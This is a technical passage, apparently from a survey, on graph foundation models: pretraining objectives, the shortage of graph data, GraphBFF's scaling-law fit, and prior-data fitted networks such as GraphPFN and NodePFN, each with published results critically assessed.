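Tang and Chen proved that enough walks, together with the distances, determine a node's whole neighbourhood. If *n* nodes lie within *r* steps and no node has too many edges, the number of walks needed grows with the larger of *nr* and *n*²/*r*². For 50 nodes within two steps, this gives 625 walks, up to an unknown constant factor. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much eight walks convey about a neighbourhood.

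In Tang and Chen's experiments, the choice of loss mattered little. Replacing it with three other contrastive losses changed the scores on nine datasets by at most about three percentage points, and adding a term for reconstructing hidden nodes gave no consistent benefit. These results are compatible with those of *GSTBench*, because Tang and Chen compared variations on one idea and never used reconstruction alone. RWPT beat GNNs trained on single datasets in most tests. In the tests with few labels, however, the GNNs used raw features while RWPT used embeddings from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, so some of its lead may come from the text.

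### Properties computed from the graph

An algorithm can compute many facts about a graph exactly, which provides training answers without human labeling. These answers do not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. The diameter, the length of the shortest route between the two nodes farthest apart, is 3 for the five friends, from Ana or Ben to Eli. The Wiener index, the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs, is 17. The Fiedler value, which is low when a graph is close to splitting into two parts, is 0.52, compared with 5 if all five were friends with one another.

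*GraphProp* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict fifteen such properties from the edges alone. It first rescales each property so that none dominates the squared error. The input is a matrix from which every edge can be recovered, because a model cannot compute a graph's diameter if some of the edges are missing. A second stage combines the transformer's output with text embeddings of the node features and trains another model on labelled graphs from several domains.

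Sun and colleagues argue that structure is more comparable across domains than features are, since a molecule and a social network both have a diameter. They described graphs to a language model and found that descriptions of structure were more similar across domains than descriptions of features. The descriptions shared a template, which may have caused part of the similarity, but a standard measure that compares local patterns directly also supported the claim.

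GraphProp's advantage was largest on graphs without node features. On IMDB-B, a set of 1,000 such graphs, it classified 85% correctly, compared with 78% for the best version of *One for All*. On PROTEINS, which has node features, the scores were 83% and 80%.

Predicting graph properties makes the model attend to global shape, which link prediction and feature reconstruction mostly neglect. But in the first stage, the model can ignore features entirely, along with any structure that the chosen properties do not reflect. Zhao and colleagues caution in their survey that simple properties may not separate graphs well, since very different graphs can have the same list of degrees. Some properties are also too slow to compute on large graphs, and Sun and colleagues designed the method for whole-graph tasks, where the graphs are small.

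### Descriptions in words

When graphs come with written descriptions, a model can learn by predicting them. *Learning Graph Representations via Predictive Language Supervision* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this on the same data. The first generates the description token by token. The second, alignment, trains a graph's representation to be more similar to the embedding of its own description than to the embeddings of other descriptions. The third, the paper's own GL-JEPA, predicts the description's embedding directly. The table gives the scores on new data without further training of the graph encoder.

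| Objective | Node classification (accuracy) | Link prediction (AUC) | Finding the matching text | Molecule classification (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 26% | 67% | 43% | 39% |
| Alignment | 56% | 72% | 75% | 52% |
| Predicting the embedding | 60% | 76% | 67% | 54% |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50% on average. None of the three did much better on molecules.

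Training a model to generate tokens rewards it for reproducing one particular wording. "Ana and Ben are friends of Cleo" and "Cleo's friends include Ben and Ana" state the same facts, but a model trained on the first is penalized for predicting the second. Alignment avoids this, but lets the model ignore anything it does not need to pick out the right description. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with small graphs that recorded a person's nationality and occupation. When the wrong descriptions all had a different nationality, the model could succeed using nationality alone, and its representations contained almost no recoverable information about occupation. In a similar artificial test, a simple classifier recovered the unneeded factor 13% of the time after alignment and 96% after GL-JEPA training. Making the wrong descriptions harder to rule out fixed the problem and put alignment slightly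 ahead of GL-JEPA, but this requires the developer to know which facts will matter later.

A version of GL-JEPA with about as many trained parameters as the alignment model also did better on nodes and links, so size alone doesn't explain GL-JEPA's advantage. However, GL-JEPA still learns only from what the description mentions, and few industrial graphs come with descriptions.

### Acacia and the web graph

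Sato's Acacia returns to next-token prediction despite the drawbacks of shuffling. The five friends, with Eli's gym membership unknown, become 14 tokens: five for people, five for friendships and four for known memberships. Each token is a list of numbers in three blocks. In a node token, the first two blocks contain the person's random identifier and their features. In an edge token, they contain the identifiers of its two ends, and in a label token, the identifiers of the person and the label. The third block gives the token's type. With a header before each token, the input has 28 tokens. The user then adds one more header, with Eli's identifier and the type "label", and the model generates the next token as its answer.

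The identifiers let a transformer find the edges that involve a given node. Long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the dot product of Cleo's identifier with itself is large, while its dot product with anyone else's is close to zero. Attention, the operation that determines which tokens a transformer draws on, uses dot products, so it can pick out the three edge tokens that contain Cleo's identifier wherever they are in the list. Sato demonstrates this with hand-made weights, though training might not produce the same weights.

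Acacia's task depends on what comes first in the input. Half of its training is label prediction. The model also learns to predict edges and labels from nodes (10% of training), edges from nodes and labels (10%), and a whole graph from nothing (7.5%). The rest covers three other combinations. A user can therefore classify nodes, predict links, group nodes without labels or generate graphs with the same weights.

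The web has many links, but they are very unevenly distributed. In a separate experiment on three crawls between November 2025 and January 2026, Common Crawl counted 279.4 million hosts (roughly, websites) and about 13.4 billion links. The 19% of hosts with at least eight links accounted for 97.3% of all links. Sato uses individual pages rather than hosts, starting from random pages and collecting others breadth-first. Small graphs are the most common in training because learning can stall if every graph is large. An 8-page graph is about 21 times as likely as a 128-page one.

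For the first 10 billion tokens, Sato derived each page's features only from its title. For the last billion, he used the first 512 words of the page and added ready-made examples of in-context learning. He gave some nodes, and sometimes whole graphs, random numbers as features, which forced the model to use the links. The whole run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

Sato tested the model, without further training, on three citation networks and on ogbn-products, a graph of Amazon products in 47 categories. "Nearby labels" means the input included any known labels in the node's neighbourhood, and "separate examples" means in-context learning from unconnected example graphs. The clustering score is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match.

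| Test | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | ogbn-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby labels | 58.2% | 39.5% | 19.9% | 66.0% |
| Chance | 41.9% | 32.4% | 19.7% | 44.2% |
| Separate examples | 54.3% | 39.4% | 37.4% | 68.4% |
| Chance | 14.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Clustering, four starting nodes | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Clustering, one starting node | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Chance accuracy is high in the first test because the model can choose only among labels in the neighbourhood, which are often all the same. On PubMed, only 60 of 19,717 papers have known labels, so many neighbourhoods contain no labels, and the model cannot answer correctly in those cases. Clustering is easier with four starting nodes because the input is usually made up of separate pieces.

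The most impressive score, 68% on ogbn-products, may depend little on graph structure. An input holds at most 128 nodes, and the neighbourhood of the product being classified can take up 32. That leaves about two nodes for each of the 47 categories, too few to show much about how products connect. Acacia probably matched the product to examples with similar features. Without examples, it could hardly group the same products.

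Acacia scored 58% on Cora, while an ordinary GNN trained on that graph scored 76% in the results that Tang and Chen list, though the conditions differed and the comparison is rough. Sato gives no scores for link prediction or graph generation, although Acacia supports both. The limit of 128 nodes is also tight for industrial data, since an average H&M product has more than three times that many neighbours. Because labels are arbitrary identifiers, Acacia cannot give a road's average speed as a label.

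Acacia spends most of its training predicting web domains. Pages often link to other pages on the same site, so this task probably trains Acacia to give linked nodes the same label. Neighbours often share a label in Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-products too, so good scores on those datasets don't show how well Acacia would handle a graph whose edges mostly join nodes with different labels.

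## Is there enough graph data, and does more of it help?

The 45 benchmark datasets that Wang and colleagues list in their survey contain roughly 30 million nodes in total, about four fifths of them atoms in molecules. Pythia, a family of language models, was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, about ten thousand times as many (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026). A node can carry more information than a token, for instance a whole abstract, but that makes up for only part of the difference.

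Much larger public graphs exist, such as the citation graph ogbn-papers100M and the web graph behind Acacia. But each is a single graph of one kind, and most developers have trained on very few graphs. *GILT* (2025), which introduces an in-context model, reports that its model was trained on 22 datasets, three earlier models (including *One for All* and GCOPE) on 3 to 9 each, and GraphAny on one. The model in *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) was trained on nine public graphs, six of which describe academic publishing.

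Wang and colleagues attribute the shortage of graph data to how graphs are made. A program can collect text and images from the web as they are, but to make a graph, someone usually has to decide what counts as a node or an edge. Companies hold very large graphs but rarely publish them.

Relational databases are a promising source because they already contain links. Each row can be a node, and each reference to a row in another table can be an edge. For *RT-J*, Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) collected 639 databases from the web, on subjects from sport to finance, and they call the result the largest open corpus of real relational data. Some databases did not declare which columns refer to other tables, so the team inferred the links from matching column names and checked that at least 80% of the values appeared in the other table. They then used a language model to propose prediction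 tasks, such as predicting a company's revenue in the next quarter, and kept the 6,023 that passed automatic checks.

The model trained on this corpus predicts numbers as well as the strongest conventional pipelines while using about a tenth as many examples. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model reading the linked tables directly, whereas the pipelines flatten them into one table, so we can learn little from this result about the value of a larger corpus.

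### One huge graph is still one graph

Developers can cut a large graph into many small ones, but these vary less than the same number of graphs from separate sources would. Kim and colleagues trained GL-JEPA on 465,307 small graphs, all taken from five networks. For the three citation networks, the number of small graphs equals the number of papers, so each small graph is apparently the neighbourhood of one paper. These neighbourhoods overlap when one paper cites another, and in all of them the features are of the same kind and an edge means a citation.

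A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose we want to know the average homophily (share of edges that join matching nodes) across graphs. If we sample *m* edges from each of *k* graphs, the variance of our estimate is

τ²/k + σ²/(km)

where τ is the standard deviation between graphs and σ the standard deviation between edges within a graph. Let τ be 0.2 and σ be 0.5. A million edges from one graph determine that graph's homophily to within about 0.0005, but the estimate for graphs in general is still off by about 0.2. Fifty thousand edges from each of 20 graphs, the same total, reduce the error to about 0.045. With a single graph, extra edges shrink only the second term.

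A pretrained model learns far more than one average, but the same limit applies to anything that varies between graphs but not within them, such as what a feature measures or how edges are recorded.

### GraphBFF

Meta's GraphBFF, by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, is the largest test so far of what a model can learn from a single graph. The team used an internal company graph with about 50 billion nodes and edges, divided into 12 node types and 20 edge types, that covers financial, social, business and infrastructure data. GraphBFF has 1.4 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Acacia. The team trained it to recover one billion hidden edges, in batches that cycled through the edge types. Training took at most 12 hours on 64 GPUs.

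Each layer combines two kinds of attention, which here means a weighted average over a node's neighbours:

- *Type-conditioned attention* averages the neighbours separately for each set of edge types, with different learned weights for each set, and adds up the results.
- *Type-agnostic attention* uses the same learned weights for every edge type. It covers nodes up to two steps away and samples at most ten neighbours at each step, which keeps the cost down for nodes with millions of edges.

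Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that the model, which combines type-conditioned and type-agnostic attention, can compute functions that neither kind of attention can compute alone. Their proof uses a case like that of an account with payments to flagged accounts and friendships with unflagged ones. Type-conditioned attention cannot distinguish one payment and three friendships from three payments and one friendship, because the average within each type is the same. Type-agnostic attention can, because the flagged share of all neighbours rises from a quarter to three quarters, but it cannot distinguish flagged accounts linked by payments from flagged accounts linked by friendships. In experiments, removing the type-agnostic part lowered scores by 3 to 6 points on most tasks. Removing the type-conditioned part, which holds about 85% of the parameters, lowered them by 17 to 30 points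 on most tasks.

The team tested GraphBFF on ten of the company's own prediction tasks, in areas such as finance and security. Seven tasks concern nodes and three concern edges, and each has between 98 and 50,000 labelled examples. The team froze the pretrained model and trained only a neural network with one or two layers on its outputs. For comparison, it trained several graph transformers from scratch on each task, including one with GraphBFF's architecture, as well as a plain neural network that ignored the edges.

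The frozen model had the best result on all ten tasks. Nine are classification tasks, which the team scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is high when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms, and its maximum is 100. On Task 1, GraphBFF scored 88.1, while the best task-specific model scored 76.9.

The largest gap was on Task 9, where GraphBFF scored 95.2 and the runner-up, the plain neural network, scored 63.7. Two of the established graph transformers, HGT and HAN, scored below 40 even with the full training data, while GraphBFF reached 87.4 with ten examples per class. The 31-point lead therefore reflects weak alternatives as well as strong pretraining. The task-specific graph models were deliberately small, about the size of the network on top of GraphBFF, and larger or better-regularised ones might have done better.

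The team also tested GraphBFF's original link predictor on the three edge tasks without any task labels. On Task 10 it scored 73.8, higher than every task-specific graph model. On Task 9 it scored 77 when the input covered one step around each edge but 39 when it covered two, so the model is much less dependable without labels.

### Which term limits the loss?

To measure the effect of scale, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, from 1 million to 4 billion parameters, on eight amounts of data, from 300,000 to 1 billion edges. They recorded the best loss on about 6 million held-out edges and fitted the formula

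L(N, D) = L_∞ + (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct edges the model learned to predict, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fit gave α_N ≈ 0.703 and N_c ≈ 21,000 for the model term, and α_D ≈ 0.188 and D_c ≈ 4.7 for the data term.

The exponents determine what a tenfold increase achieves. Ten times the parameters multiply the model term by 10^(−0.703) ≈ 0.20, a cut of about 80%. Ten times the data multiply the data term by 10^(−0.188) ≈ 0.65, a cut of about 35%. This might seem to favour larger models, but the benefit also depends on how large each term already is. For GraphBFF as trained, the terms are

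- model: (21,000 / 1.4 billion)^0.703 ≈ 0.0004
- data: (4.7 / 1 billion)^0.188 ≈ 0.027

The data term is about 67 times larger, so the loss is high mainly because data is scarce. The table shows what the formula predicts for other choices.

| Parameters | Edges | Model term | Data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (as trained) | 1 billion | 0.0004 | 0.0272 | 0.0276 |
| 14 billion | 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0272 | 0.0273 |
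| 1.4 billion | 10 billion | 0.0004 | 0.0176 | 0.0180 |
| 14 million | 1 billion | 0.0103 | 0.0272 | 0.0375 |

Ten times the data would reduce the loss about 30 times as much as ten times the parameters would. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that model and data must grow together, which is right in principle, but their exponents imply very different rates. To keep the data and parameter terms of the loss in proportion, ten times the data needs less than twice the parameters. Data would also run out, since even this graph could supply only about 50 billion edges, and training on that many would still leave nearly half of the data term.

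These figures depend on the choice of formula. Barkeshli and colleagues trace its form to Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language-model scaling, and consider that form a poor choice. When they refitted Chinchilla's results with a separate curve for each model size, the squared error fell to about a sixth of its earlier value, partly because separate curves can fit the data more flexibly. The data exponent then ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on model size. GraphBFF's single pair of exponents may hide similar variation, which matters most when extrapolating beyond the sizes tested. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also give no value for L_∞, so it is unclear how much of the total loss more data could remove.

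### How far GraphBFF's results carry

The test graphs were not in the pretraining data and had no edges connecting them to it, so GraphBFF could not have memorised them. But they came from what Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the same data universe, with a fixed set of node types and a fixed list of features for each type. This avoids the problem with the H&M products and the city roads, where the same column means different things in each. To handle a new node type or feature, GraphBFF needs it either to be mapped onto an existing one or to be given new weights and further training.

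Bahi calls a model a foundation model in the weak sense if it transfers between tasks on one fixed graph, and in the strong sense if it transfers across graphs and domains. GraphBFF is between the two because it handles new graphs but not new domains. Its results are good evidence that a company with one very large, consistently recorded graph can train a model once and reuse it for many purposes. They are much weaker evidence about graphs in general, and outsiders cannot check them on the same data because the graph is private.

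The scaling law is also limited because the compute needed to train on an edge depends on how many neighbours its two ends have. An average H&M product has hundreds, whereas a road segment usually leads to only a few others, so a billion edges from H&M's graph could take far more compute than a billion from a road network. In a language model, every token takes about the same compute. Training N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, and this formula makes it possible to calculate the best division of a compute budget between parameters and data. Because edges vary, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues treat any best division as specific to one graph and one way of sampling it.

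The law also describes only how well the model predicts hidden edges, not how well it performs on later tasks. The team ran the ten tasks only with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show whether a lower loss led to better performance. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Ma and colleagues in which the loss of self-supervised graph models kept falling as the models and datasets grew, but performance on later tasks showed no clear trend.

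### Molecules

Molecules are better suited to scaling because carbon is the same element in every dataset. More molecular data is also available. Wang and colleagues describe JMP, a model trained on about 120 million atomic systems from four sources.

Wang and colleagues also report two exponents from Frey and colleagues' work on chemical models, 0.17 for the largest dataset and 0.26 for graph networks that predict the forces between atoms. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in scale cuts the reducible loss by 32% and 45% respectively. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted scaling laws to 138 molecular models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters. It found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, as in language modelling, whereas GraphBFF's exponents imply that one should grow much faster than the other.

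According to Wang and colleagues, a third study, by Chen and colleagues, found that pretraining helps most when labelled data are scarce and can hurt when they are plentiful. The study found no simple relation between the amount of data and the best model size. As the amount of data grew, models given molecules as graphs improved faster than models given them as strings of characters.

Outside chemistry, researchers first had to decide how to measure the amount of data, since a molecule with 20 atoms and a network with a million users each count as one graph. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws on Graphs* (2024) found that the number of nodes or edges predicts performance better than the number of graphs, even when the task is to classify whole graphs. Counting nodes or edges is a sensible way to measure the amount of training data, but it treats a billion edges from one company as equal to a billion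 edges from a thousand sources.

Most of the evidence suggests that increasing model size alone helps. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) compared transformers with 15, 90 and 160 million parameters. Larger models did better in three of four comparisons, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In the fourth, on finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, the largest model did slightly worse than the 90-million-parameter model.

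### A scaling law without transfer

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a graph. In the main experiment, which used a single random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, the loss fell as a power of both model size and data size. Many researchers have suggested that scaling laws like these come from power laws in the data. In text, for example, a few words are very common and most are rare. This graph had no such pattern, since its nodes all had similar degrees. A second graph, with very unequal degrees, gave similar results.

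The table compares the exponents with those for language and for GraphBFF. "Word pairs" means artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real English. The cuts apply to the part of the loss that more parameters or data can remove.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Cut from 10× parameters | Cut from 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
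| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 91% | 82% |
| Word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 89% | 72% |
| English text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 68% | 61% |
| GraphBFF | 0.70 | 0.19 | 80% | 35% |

GraphBFF gained the least from additional data, though the comparison is rough because the networks, tasks and fitting methods differ. One conjecture is that each new edge adds less information than a new piece of text because edges from the same graph have overlapping neighbourhoods.

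The random walks also limit what one can conclude from any scaling law for a single graph. Each node was a token with its own learned representation, so the transformer was learning which nodes follow which in that one graph. That knowledge would be useless on another graph, where the same tokens would stand for different nodes. A smooth power law can therefore appear even if the model has learned nothing that transfers. To find out whether more data helps a model on unfamiliar graphs, researchers have to vary the number of training graphs and test on graphs from other sources.

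### More graphs instead of more edges

Finkelshtein and colleagues trained TS-GNN and GraphAny on one, three, five, seven and nine graphs and tested them on 20 others. TS-GNN's average accuracy rose steadily as the number of graphs increased, while GraphAny's did not change. The two were about equal with up to three training graphs. GraphAny learns only how to combine five ready-made predictions, so more data probably helps it little. Finkelshtein and colleagues do not claim a scaling law, since nine graphs are too few.

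Knowledge graphs show the same upward trend. *Flock* (2025) introduces a model that fills in missing facts, and its results on 41 test graphs improved consistently as the number of pretraining graphs grew. *Multi-Domain Riemannian Graph Gluing for Building Graph Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for graphs from several domains, accuracy with one labelled example per class rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining datasets. Each doubling of the number of datasets therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy, which is hard to sustain when so few varied datasets exist. Adding datasets also helped less when there were more labelled examples.

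More graphs do not always help. *Hydra* (2026) compares a model trained on 32 networks that change over time with one trained on 64, testing both on the same 20 unseen networks. With the larger training set, the score on one classification task hardly changed, from 0.753 to 0.755, but the average error in predicting the number of edges rose by almost half, from 0.046 to 0.068. Doubling both the number of layers and the width of the model trained on 64 networks reduced this error to 0.053, still worse than with 32 networks, and tripling them helped less. Part of the problem was evidently that the original model was too small for the more varied data, but the composition of the additional networks may matter too. By contrast, according to Wang and colleagues, MiNT, a model for transaction networks, improved consistently as its developers increased the number of training networks to 64.

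Nobody can yet predict how much adding another graph to the training data will help. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) similarly reports early evidence that more data from several domains help, but no model that predicts by how much. Topic labels are of limited use for choosing the graphs. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* found that adding topics to the training data usually helped, but differences between datasets on the same topic often mattered more.

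*A Common Language for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison of variety with repetition. It used artificial graphs because a program can generate as many as the experiment needs. Every model received 16,384 training graphs in total, but the number of distinct graphs ranged from 256, each repeated about 64 times, to 16,384, each used once. More distinct graphs led to better predictions on all five real test graphs. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the model always ranks the right answer first and 50 if it always ranks it second, rose from 69 to 82 on a Wikipedia graph and from 62 to 76 on one from the photo site Flickr. The amount of training was identical, so the improvement came from seeing new graphs rather than repeats. But the same mechanisms generated all the graphs, so the experiment did not test whether adding new kinds of graph helps.

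## Can artificial graphs replace a real corpus?

Real graphs are scarce, but a program can generate artificial ones without limit. The developers of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) write a generator of random datasets and train the model on its output. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They designed it for ordinary prediction problems, where each example has features and a label and there are no edges. Training repeats four steps:

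1. Draw a random rule for how labels depend on features.
2. Generate a dataset that follows the rule.
3. Hide some of the labels.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the hidden labels a higher probability.

The network is not given the rule, and the next dataset follows a different one, so it has to learn to infer a rule from labelled examples rather than memorise answers. After training, a user enters a real dataset, and the network fills in the missing labels in one pass by in-context learning, with the labelled examples as the prompt.

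### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each possible rule (the prior), raises or lowers it according to how well the rule explains the labelled examples, and averages the rules' predictions, weighted by the new probabilities. Training pushes a PFN towards the same answer, although it carries out none of these steps explicitly.

In the earlier chain Cleo–Dev–Eli, Cleo is a gym member, Dev is not, and we want to know whether Eli's status matches Dev's. Suppose each pair of friends matches with probability 0.8 in 70% of the generator's datasets and with probability 0.1 in the other 30%. On average, 1,000 generated chains divide as follows.

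| Rule | Chains | First pair differs | First pair differs, second matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends usually match | 700 | 140 | 112 |
| Friends rarely match | 300 | 270 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 139 |

The model cannot tell the 410 chains in the third column apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability *q* that the second pair matches. Its total loss on them is

−139 ln *q* − 271 ln(1 − *q*)

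which is lowest at *q* = 139/410, or 34%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The first pair lowers the probability of the "usually match" rule from 70% to 140/410, and (140/410) × 0.8 + (270/410) × 0.1 = 139/410.

Müller and colleagues proved the general result that, up to a constant, the training loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the exact Bayesian ones. A sufficiently flexible network with the lowest possible loss would therefore match them. They checked this with Gaussian processes, random functions for which a formula gives the exact answer, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similarly close agreement for a transformer trained on generators with only two, five or ten possible rules.

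These results concern data from the generator. They do not guarantee good predictions on a real dataset whose labels follow a rule the generator rarely or never uses.

### Which examples inform which

A PFN is usually a transformer whose attention is restricted so that each example, labelled or unlabelled, can use information from other examples only if they are labelled. If Dev's and Eli's memberships are unknown, for instance, the model can use Ana, Ben and Cleo to predict Eli's, but not Dev. The prediction for Eli is therefore the same whether or not the user also asks about Dev.

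This makes sense for a table of unrelated rows, but Dev is Eli's only friend, so Dev's hours of exercise are useful evidence about Eli even if nobody knows whether Dev is a member. A PFN for graphs needs some way to pass that information from Dev to Eli.

### Nodes as table rows

One way is to put it in Eli's row before giving the table to the model. Developers can then use existing PFNs for tables, such as TabPFN, which infer each column's role from the labelled rows.

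G2T-FM, the system of Eremeev and colleagues, adds several kinds of columns to a node's own features:

- the mean, maximum and minimum of each numerical feature among its neighbours, and the share of neighbours in each category
- its degree and its PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with links from other high-scoring nodes
- coordinates that describe its position in the whole graph, calculated from the graph's Laplacian matrix
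- the averaged output of a GNN run on random inputs, which can help to distinguish nodes in similar positions.

Cleo's row would start with 6 for her own hours, 5, 8 and 1 for her friends' hours, and 3 for her degree. Eli's would start with 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. G2T-FM passes the table to TabPFNv2 or LimiX, another tabular model. Both can predict numbers as well as categories, so the method works for the speeds in the road data.

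Hayler, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar system, TAG, in *Bringing Graphs to the Table*. TAG averages features over neighbourhoods of one to four steps and adds three kinds of structural columns. The resulting tables can have 90,000 labelled rows and 40,000 columns, while the version of TabPFN that TAG uses accepts at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TAG therefore samples many smaller tables, makes predictions from each, and weights the predictions by their accuracy on held-out labelled nodes. Hayler and colleagues describe TAG as needing no pretraining on graphs, although one set of structural columns comes from a pretrained message-passing network.

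Summaries lose information that the tabular model cannot recover. Suppose an account has two neighbours, a new one with a large payment and an old one with a small payment. Swapping the payments would not change the mean, maximum or minimum of any column, even though a large payment from a new account may be the key sign of fraud.

### GraphPFN

*GraphPFN* (Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding message passing to LimiX. LimiX represents a table as a grid of vectors, roughly one per cell. Attention runs across the columns of each row, so a node's own features can interact, and across the rows of each column, following the PFN pattern. GraphPFN adds to each block a layer in which nodes attend only to their neighbours. Information flows both ways along each edge, whether or not the nodes have labels, so Dev's hours can now reach Eli.

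The team froze LimiX and trained only the new layers, on 1.6 million artificial datasets over about 36 hours. According to the conference slides by Eremeev and colleagues, these datasets contain more than a billion nodes, over 30 times as many as the 45 benchmark datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. The team trained GraphPFN to fill in labels and recover hidden links, but weighted link recovery only a tenth as much in the loss.

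The generator builds the edges first.

The generator creates communities with degree-corrected stochastic block models, which divide nodes into groups, make links within groups more or less likely than links between them, and give some nodes more links than others. Eremeev and colleagues found that the clusters from a single model looked too neatly separated, so the generator combines two levels of graphs. The first level might contain one graph of 300 nodes and one of 200, and the second a single graph of 500. The generator matches the nodes across levels at random and keeps every edge from either level. Each node then belongs to two unrelated groups, so the clusters overlap.

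**Popular nodes.** The generator then adds nodes one at a time, linking each to a few existing nodes chosen with probability proportional to their degree. If a sixth person joined the five friends and formed one link, it would go to Cleo with probability 3/10 and to Eli with probability 1/10. This process produces a dense core surrounded by many nodes with few links.

**Causes and effects.** A small neural network with random weights produces the features and labels. The generator feeds it random numbers, sometimes with each node's degree or PageRank, and uses the values of some neurons as features and the value of another as the label. Earlier neurons influence later ones, and the unused neurons act as hidden common causes. With probability *p*, a neuron combines values from neighbouring nodes; otherwise, it uses only the node's own values. The generator draws *p* from 0, 0.1, and so on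 up to 1 for each dataset, so labels depend heavily on the graph in some datasets and hardly at all in others.

### Which ingredients matter

Eremeev and colleagues replaced the edge generator with simpler ones and repeated the pretraining. The table shows how the resulting models scored on new graphs without further training. Each score has a maximum of 100, and the average is only a rough guide because it combines two measures. The labels are prices on the H&M product graph in hm-prices and advertising click rates in avazu-ctr.

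| Edge generator | Average of eight datasets | hm-prices | avazu-ctr | city-roads-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 57.7 | 70.6 | 21.0 | 63.6 |
| Popular nodes | 60.2 | 70.9 | 27.4 | 63.1 |
| Communities, one level | 63.0 | 78.2 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Full generator | 62.5 | 77.3 | 31.4 | 64.0 |

Communities made the largest difference, but the one-level version also gives nodes unequal degrees, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects. The extra level and the added low-degree nodes brought no measurable benefit. The full generator scored slightly lower on average, but repeating the pretraining with a different random seed changes scores by a similar amount. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different training procedure, the full generator performed better. The experiment did not vary the feature generator, so it gives no evidence about how much the causal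 part matters.

On the road data, even random edges worked almost as well as the alternatives. In a sample of 10,000 artificial graphs, none had an average distance between nodes of more than 10 steps, far less than in the road network. Eremeev and colleagues acknowledge that their generator does not cover traffic networks. GraphPFN still predicted road speeds better than GNNs trained on those roads, probably because LimiX uses the features well.

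The pretraining itself matters. When the team gave the graph layers random weights and fine-tuned the whole model, it scored 52 on the tolokers-2 dataset, compared with 63 when it started from the pretrained layers.

*Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents NodePFN, which reverses the order of generation by creating features and labels before links. The links depend on the labels in half of the graphs, with a homophily setting between 0.1 and 0.9, and are random in the other half. The team trained NodePFN from scratch on about 250,000 graphs of 1,024 nodes each.

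The choice of generator had surprisingly little effect on some of NodePFN's results. On Cora, where linked papers usually share a subject, NodePFN scored 82%. It scored 80% after training only on graphs generated with low homophily settings, and 81% after training only on random links, which contain no information about labels. Preprocessing may explain this. Before running NodePFN, users can average each node's features with those of its neighbours, and Choi and colleagues chose the number of rounds separately for each dataset. They used four rounds for Cora and none for Wisconsin, where links mostly join unlike nodes, so the preprocessing had already adapted to homophily. Training only on graphs with popular nodes did reduce the score on Cora, to 74%.

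Platonov and colleagues suggest three reasons why GraphPFN outperforms NodePFN: a newer architecture, initial weights from LimiX, and a more complex generator. The GraphPFN experiment makes the generator a less likely explanation, at least with respect to how it produces edges.

### Links and changing graphs

GraphPFN relies on labelled nodes, so it cannot predict links. A PFN can predict links if each table row is a pair of nodes, labelled by whether they are linked. TFMLinker does this for graphs with one kind of edge, and *KGPFN* (2026) uses PFNs to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs.

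In graphs that change over time, past events provide the labels. *StreamTab* (2026) represents each pair of nodes as a table row summarising their earlier interactions and the activity of both nodes. It gives a frozen tabular model the most recent real interactions, along with alternatives that did not happen, as labelled examples. *A Common Language for Dynamic Graphs* describes each possible interaction by 31 numbers, such as how recently the pair was in contact, plus its rank among the candidates on each number. It also trains the tabular model further on artificial sequences. In some sequences, a contact makes another contact between the same pair more likely, and in others less likely, so the model must infer which applies from the labelled examples.

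*To Learn is to Wander* (Tichelman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Wander, a model trained to complete partly hidden graphs by predicting missing labels or edges. Artificial graphs were not enough to prepare it for knowledge graphs, because the relations in knowledge graphs arise differently in different fields and are hard to imitate. Tichelman and colleagues therefore added three real knowledge graphs, which account for half of the training steps in the last 150 of 350 epochs.

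### Real data, artificial data or both

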